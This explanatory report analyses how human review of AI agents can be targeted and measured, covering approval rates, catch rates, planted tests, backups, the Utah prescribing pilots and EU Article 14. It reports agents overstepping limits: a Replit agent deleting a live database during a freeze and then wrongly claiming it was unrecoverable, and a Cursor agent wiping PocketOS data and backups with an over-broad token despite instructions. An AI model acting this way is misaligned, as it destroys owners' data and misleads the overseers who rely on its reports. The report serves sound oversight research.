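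*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, doubts that gradual disempowerment would leave everybody without power. Even if people no longer earned wages, some would still own capital, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. The reply considers it much more likely that a few owners and officials would end up with most of the power, or that misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe. It guesses that all humans losing power despite technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes.

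It also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to understand and respond to it. This is a good answer for harms that people notice while they can still act, but it is less reassuring when the process also affects what people notice. The reply's own best case for the theory describes such a process, in which most people choose AI systems that play down the danger because they don't want to hear about it.

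Jedlička makes a different criticism, that the feedback loops in both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues only make things worse. Jedlička argues that people also organize, resist and change course, as they have with earlier technologies. This criticism seems right for any forecast of steady decline, but resistance does not always help. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it.

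### Reviewing only irreversible actions

Data on today's agents give some evidence of how much review a small class of actions would require. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, which are single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message, by agents that customers had built on its models. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified each call from its context. It found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

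If the same 0.8% applied to the agent in the worked example, 800 of its 100,000 yearly proposals would be irreversible. Reviewing only those would cost $800 instead of $100,000, or the owner could spend the original budget and give each one 125 times as much attention. Even with only a 50% chance that the $10 million proposal was among the 800, a reviewer with a catch rate of 13.6% would save $680,000 a year on average.

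This is a strong reason to reserve human review for a small class of actions, if the owner can identify that class correctly. A deletion looks reversible if a backup seems to exist, but a model given only one tool call may be unable to tell whether the backup works. Irreversible actions are also not always important, since emails to customers can't be unsent but most do no harm.

The study cannot show harm that builds up across steps. Anthropic had no reliable way to link its customers' requests into sessions, so Claude judged each action on its own. An agent might make 10,000 edits that are each easy to undo, but undoing them all a month later could mean discarding a month of work that depends on them. Each of the 1,000 connections in the earlier example might also count as reversible and low-risk.

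Human involvement appeared in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, where long sequences are more likely, compared with 87% on the simplest. Anthropic could not always distinguish real use from tests and simulations in the sample, and it could not see reviews that took place later in a customer's own systems. The 0.8% is therefore a rough estimate for single actions and does not set an upper limit on irreversible harm.

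### Backups compared with vetoes

Owners can also make more actions reversible, so that fewer of them need review. Two well-known incidents help to compare this with a veto.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Lemkin had also told the agent not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent then said nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and wrote, in a post quoted by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

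In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use for reservations and payments. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the data and the backups with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. The agent was working in a test environment and trying to fix a mismatch in its login credentials. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) adds that the agent ignored instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless explicitly asked to.

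The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* reports that PocketOS eventually recovered its data, but warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account.

A veto could have prevented either deletion, but neither agent stopped to ask for approval. Lemkin had in effect already refused, and his agent acted anyway. The rollback worked even though nobody had foreseen the deletion. PocketOS also had backups, but they were on the same storage volume as the live data, and Railway's system deleted both without asking for confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. A recent copy stored elsewhere would have limited the damage to an interruption.

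To compare the costs, suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of deleting a company's database. Losing the data for good would cost $1 million, while restoring a backup would cost $20,000 in lost business. A separate backup costs $600 a year, and the prompt costs too little to matter.

| Protection | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|
| None | $10,000 |
| Approval prompt with a 13.6% catch rate | $8,640 |
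| Backup that always works | $800 |
| Backup that fails one time in ten | $1,780 |
| Unreliable backup and approval prompt | about $1,620 |

The prompt would need a catch rate of 92% to match the reliable backup. Once that backup exists, the prompt saves only $27 more a year, so it is hardly worth having if it interrupts people often. If the backup sometimes fails, the prompt saves $160 a year. Testing the backup would be a better use of the reviewer's time than reading more prompts.

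Narrower permissions might have taken even less effort. The agent at PocketOS found an access token that worked far outside its test environment. If the token had worked only there, the agent could not have deleted the live data. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) stress limiting an agent's privileges with controls outside the model. Such controls matter here because both agents ignored their instructions. After Lemkin's loss, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, according to SFist (2025).

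Staged release limits harm in a similar way. If a faulty update would cost $1 million across all customers and the fault appears among the first 1%, the loss is about $10,000. Staged release fails if the fault takes months to appear and the release takes a week. Limits on individual purchases can fail too. An agent limited to $100 per purchase can still spend $10 million in 100,000 purchases, so the owner has to limit the total.

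### Harms that no backup undoes

Restoring a database doesn't remove a copy that somebody else already has. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make a patient's medical records private again. Backups can't undo physical injury either. In Anthropic's February study, retrieving patients' records and moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories were among the riskiest groups of actions. Their average risk scores were 4.4 and 4.8, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 10.

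A company that sends a false warning to 10,000 customers can send a correction, but some customers may already have acted on the warning. Holding messages for ten minutes before they go out gives the company another chance to veto them, but this only helps if someone looks at them during that time.

For such actions, the owner has to either refuse the agent access or review how it uses that access. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that let users always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. A user might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Human vetoes are probably most useful just before an action's effects leave the owner's control.

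### Whole plans and running totals

Reviewers can judge several actions together. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent presents its whole plan, and the user can edit or refuse it before any work begins. A reviewer who saw a plan to connect 1,000 systems could ask about the combined danger, which would be easy to miss in 1,000 separate approval prompts.

But a plan can't include everything. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in response to an unexpected problem, so the deletion would probably not have appeared in any plan. Anthropic notes that agents often meet situations their plans didn't cover, and that work divided among several agents is harder to follow. Reviewing the plan is therefore useful alongside controls on dangerous actions, but a poor replacement for them.

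Running totals can reveal harm that neither a plan nor a single action shows. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office and lost money over the month. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. Each discount cost little, but anyone who checked the accounts every week could have seen the trend and intervened.

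Suppose an agent's actions lose $1 each on average, but the results vary independently with a standard deviation of $50. No single result would reveal the problem. After 10,000 actions, the expected total loss is $10,000, or two standard deviations of the total. After 40,000 actions, it is about $40,000, or four standard deviations, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Monitoring the total therefore suits only losses the owner can afford while the evidence accumulates, and it does not protect against a single $10 million mistake.

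Some users already seem to supervise in this broader way. Anthropic's February study found that experienced users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. But they interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. This may be because they watch the overall work instead of each step, but they may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction.

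Totals that cover many companies are much harder to keep. A reviewer in one company can count that company's connections or losses, but not the jobs or decisions that a whole economy has handed to AI. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators, who check only intermittently, lack the tools to oversee agents effectively. The network of agencies that Kasirzadeh proposes would need access to records from many companies and the authority to act when no single proposal looks worth refusing.

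## How to judge a reviewer when the important cases are rare

An owner who has decided which actions a person should review still has to find out how well that person reviews them. Counting the disasters that the reviewer stops would take far too long. To be 95% confident that a reviewer catches at least 90% of disasters, the owner would have to see 29 caught in a row, because a reviewer with a lower catch rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing that. At one disaster in every 100,000 proposals, the agent in the worked example would take about 29 years to propose that many. Owners therefore use measures that provide data faster, but the most common ones give little information about how well a reviewer handles rare cases.

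### Approval rates

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in March, and suggested that many of them are approving by reflex. They may well be, but a careful reviewer could have the same approval rate. In the worked example, a careful reviewer who vetoed 3,000 of the 100,000 proposals might stop 90 of the 100 harmful ones, along with 2,910 harmless ones that looked suspicious. Someone who vetoed 3,000 at random would also approve 97%, but would stop only about three harmful ones.

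An approval rate limits the possible catch rate only when vetoes are rarer than harmful proposals. A reviewer who vetoes 50 proposals when 100 are harmful can't have caught more than half of them. In the worked example, 97% approval means 30 vetoes for every harmful proposal, so the catch rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have improved, or the mix of prompts may have changed. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Actions that never trigger a prompt don't count towards the approval rate. If somebody refuses 3 of 100 prompts while another 900 actions run without one, the approval rate is 97%, but 99.7% of the agent's actions go ahead.

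Users rejected 39% of plans, 13 times the rate at which they rejected commands. An approval rate therefore depends heavily on what the agent asks people to approve, and a company could change it considerably by asking the same reviewers to approve different things.

### Average accuracy

Researchers usually judge combinations of people and AI by average performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

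Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) analyzed only experiments with generative AI. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. The analysis covers 420 papers, nearly all different from the earlier ones. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second result comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The results also varied widely between experiments.

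These findings are a good reason to doubt that adding a person improves an AI system's average decision. They are much weaker evidence about rare vetoes, because a reviewer can make the average decision worse and still reduce the expected loss. Suppose a reviewer in the worked example wrongly vetoes 1,000 harmless proposals and catches only one harmful proposal, the one that would lose $10 million. The share of correct decisions drops from 99.9% without a reviewer to 98.9%, so the reviewer would look like a failure in an experiment that measured only accuracy. But the wrong vetoes lose $20,000 and the review costs $100,000, so the reviewer is still worth about $9.9 million.

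Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This is consistent with the argument for sending people only the proposals they can judge best, although the finding is a correlation across studies and may have other causes.

### What a clean record rules out

Another common measure is how long a system has run without a serious failure. Suppose each case independently has a probability *q* of failing. The chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *q*)^*n*, or roughly exp(−*qn*). This equals 5% when *qn* is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So

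95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean cases ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were above this bound, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but we can't confirm that from the record. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

| Cases | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
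| 500 | 0.6% | 0.95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.047% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 63,000 |

The agent in the worked example would need three years to make 300,000 proposals. Its developer would probably replace the underlying model several times in that period, and one model's record may not apply to the next. A developer with many customers could collect 300,000 cases much faster, but only if those customers notice and report failures.

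Even a long clean record doesn't show whether the reviewer or the agent deserves the credit. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 proposals a year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being disastrous. The chance of a year without a disaster is 37% if the reviewer approves everything and 90% if the reviewer catches 90% of disasters. A clean year is only about 2.5 times as likely with the better reviewer, so it is weak evidence for deciding whether to keep paying for review.

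### Utah's acne pilot

Regulators have to interpret clean records when they decide how quickly to relax human review. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that in October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's three-stage plan for AI prescribing. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation. To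 move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Seeing no serious adverse events in 100 patients rules out only rates above about 3%, and seeing none in 500 rules out rates above 0.6%. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no such harm among 500 patients.

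The agreement target is also a fairly weak test. A system that physicians would agree with only 92% of the time in the long run would still have an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement among 100 patients. The agreement rate gives every error the same weight, so a dispute about the strength of a cream counts as much as a missed skin cancer. Physicians who see the system's prescription first may also accept it too easily, so it would be more informative to have them write their own before seeing it.

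Physicians can also disagree with each other. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the system's renewal decisions, and that agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review. The second review apparently settled about two thirds of the disagreements in the system's favor. The pilot had reported no safety incidents at that point.

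The best argument for relaxing review after so few acne patients is that the system offers only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). It can't prescribe drugs such as oral isotretinoin, which treats severe acne but can cause serious birth defects. This restriction makes the worst outcomes less severe, which no number of clean cases could show. The same 500 clean cases would be less reassuring for the renewal pilot, because a mistake with its drugs, which treat conditions such as diabetes and depression, could do more harm.

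The state also left the company responsible for harms that the early stages might not reveal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and bars Nolla Health from limiting its liability for medical harm through its terms of service.

### Weighting catches by severity

*Keeping an Eye on AI* judges human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For someone who reviews proposals, the corresponding measure is

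weighted catch rate = expected loss on vetoed harmful proposals / expected loss on all harmful proposals

This is the share of total loss removed, on which reviewer B came out far ahead of reviewer A.

A year's record is too short for calculating this rate, because a single decision would determine the result. Someone who catches half of all $10 million proposals would score close to zero in some years and close to 100% in others. It is better to test the reviewer on many cases of each severity and then multiply each catch rate by the expected loss for that class, as in this example:

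| Kind of proposal | Expected loss per year | Catch rate in tests | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small harm | $9,000 | 20% | $1,800 |
| Serious harm | $90,000 | 40% | $36,000 |
| Largest harm | $10,000,000 | 60% | $6,000,000 |

This reviewer catches only 22% of harmful proposals but removes 60% of the expected loss. If the 60% rate in the last row comes from 100 tests, its margin of error is about ten percentage points, or $1 million a year, either way. The other two rates hardly affect the total, so the owner should spend most of the testing budget on the largest harms.

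The weighted rate doesn't measure how large those harms are. If the worst proposal would cost $1 million instead of $10 million, this reviewer's weighted catch rate would still be 58%, but the review would be worth only about a tenth as much. The owner has to estimate the possible losses separately, which is hard because their distribution is heavy-tailed.

### Planted tests

Measuring how often reviewers catch a danger that almost never occurs requires creating test cases. Airport security has done this for decades. Software adds images of weapons or explosives to X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then reveals that they were tests.

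Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, also used planted cases. It measured the testers' average to within about two percentage points but revealed almost nothing about any one of them, because each person got only one planted command. An owner who wants to assess a particular reviewer has to test that person repeatedly. With one test every working day, a reviewer could achieve the 29 catches in a row within six weeks instead of 29 years.

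The owner also has to count wrong vetoes of ordinary proposals, because a reviewer who refuses everything would pass every planted test.

Planted tests can also make reviewers more alert than they would otherwise be. People search more carefully when targets are common, and an owner who plants one dangerous proposal in every 100 makes danger 1,000 times as common as disasters are in the worked example. The measured catch rate may therefore overstate how well a reviewer would do without tests. This matters less if the tests continue indefinitely, because the extra alertness then improves real reviews too. But the results apply only to the kinds of danger that somebody thought to plant.

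A test should also check that a refusal stops the action. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, which seem to give people control but make no difference. The agent that deleted Lemkin's database had already been told to change nothing. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text of a prompt, so it tested people's decisions but not whether their refusals would have worked. An owner could test both by having an agent propose a destructive action in a disposable copy of the system.

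### Near misses and vetoed proposals

Near misses can suggest which dangerous proposals to plant when testing a reviewer, and they are probably more realistic than invented ones. In one entry from Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehavior, an agent tried to restructure a live database. Another agent, asked to "cancel my job", searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

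Near misses also accumulate faster than disasters. Suppose an agent has, on average, 100 near misses and one disaster a year, and a new safeguard halves both rates. The drop from about 100 near misses to about 50 would be clear within a year. But a year without a disaster has a 37% chance at the old rate and a 61% chance at the new one, so it would be almost no evidence that the safeguard worked.

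Counting near misses works only if near misses and disasters have the same causes. With heavy-tailed harm they may not, as in the example of the fire insurer who prevented 95% of fires but not the largest ones. The count also depends on how willing people are to report. If a company starts to reward reports, the number of reported near misses may double even as its agents become safer. A useful record also states what stopped each incident, since a near miss that ended by luck is not evidence of good review.

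An owner can also learn from vetoed proposals by running a sample of them in a copy of the system, or by asking an expert what the proposals would have done, to estimate how much loss the vetoes prevented and how much value they destroyed. Counting the vetoes is not enough. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block by the automated check, and calls this evidence that the check is "doing real work". But the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Gusto's figure could therefore occur even if every block were a mistake.

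A reviewer may be doing well even if most of the vetoes in the sample were unnecessary, because a tiny chance of a large enough loss justifies a veto. The owner should ask whether each veto was reasonable given what the reviewer knew.

The owner also can't learn what the reviewer missed by checking vetoed proposals. That requires checking a sample of approvals, and the 3/*n* bound applies again. If all 3,000 approvals in a sample prove harmless, as many as one approval in 1,000 could still be harmful, which is no lower than the rate among all proposals in the worked example.

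### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic has also compared human approval with its automated check by grading harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model rated each session on Anthropic's 0-to-10 severity scale and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

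Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more (such as deleted production data) that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was lower with the automated check at every severity level Anthropic tested. This is better evidence than an approval rate because it measures harm in people's actual work and accounts for severity.

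The comparison is still not randomized, because users or their employers chose the mode. People who chose the automated check may have had safer tasks, better backups or more experience. The bias could also run the other way, since the automated check lets agents work for longer, which creates more opportunities for harm.

The flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, of which 100 contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 100. If they flag 1,587 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those contain serious harm. If they flag 4,167 automated sessions, perhaps because they also flag blocked attempts, only 2.4% do. The two modes would be equally dangerous, and the gap would come entirely from the number of harmless sessions flagged.

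The grading model may introduce another bias. If it misses the same dangers as the automated check, harm that gets past the check will also be missing from the results. Human graders who don't know which mode each session used could test for this by grading a sample of sessions.

A randomized trial would assign each session to one of the two modes and count serious harm in all sessions, flagged or not. If serious harm occurs in one session in 10,000 under one mode and half as often under the other, the trial would need about 470,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large AI developer could run such a trial, but most companies that use agents could not.

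### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems without requiring any of these measurements. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reproduce the full text of Article 14. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it during use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its context. The system must enable those people to do the following, as far as is appropriate:

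- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure one. Its most specific requirement is that when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Even this rule sets only the number of reviewers, not how well they must perform. Two people who each catch 13.6% of errors would together catch 25% if their mistakes were independent, but only 13.6% if they always missed the same ones.

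These duties won't apply to one large group of high-risk systems until December 2027, and many agents fall outside Article 14. Nannini and colleagues class an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but the duties they list for a typical coding agent come from other rules, including transparency rules.

Technical standards could still introduce a test of catch rates. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft European standard on human oversight had not reached public consultation by early 2026, although the standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of the year. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes checking compliance partly by assessing whether operators can supervise a system and intervene when necessary. Planted tests would be one way to assess this.

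Langer and colleagues expect such checks to range from simple checklists to experiments in which researchers record which errors people catch while overseeing a system. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the reviewer has had training, but the reviewer may still approve nearly every dangerous proposal. Experiments can reveal this, but they are expensive, need expert staff and may have to be repeated whenever the system or the reviewer changes. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the results are unclear. This may be too lenient for rare disasters, because a reviewer who misses nearly all of them could easily get a clear pass on the checklist and so never be tested in an experiment.
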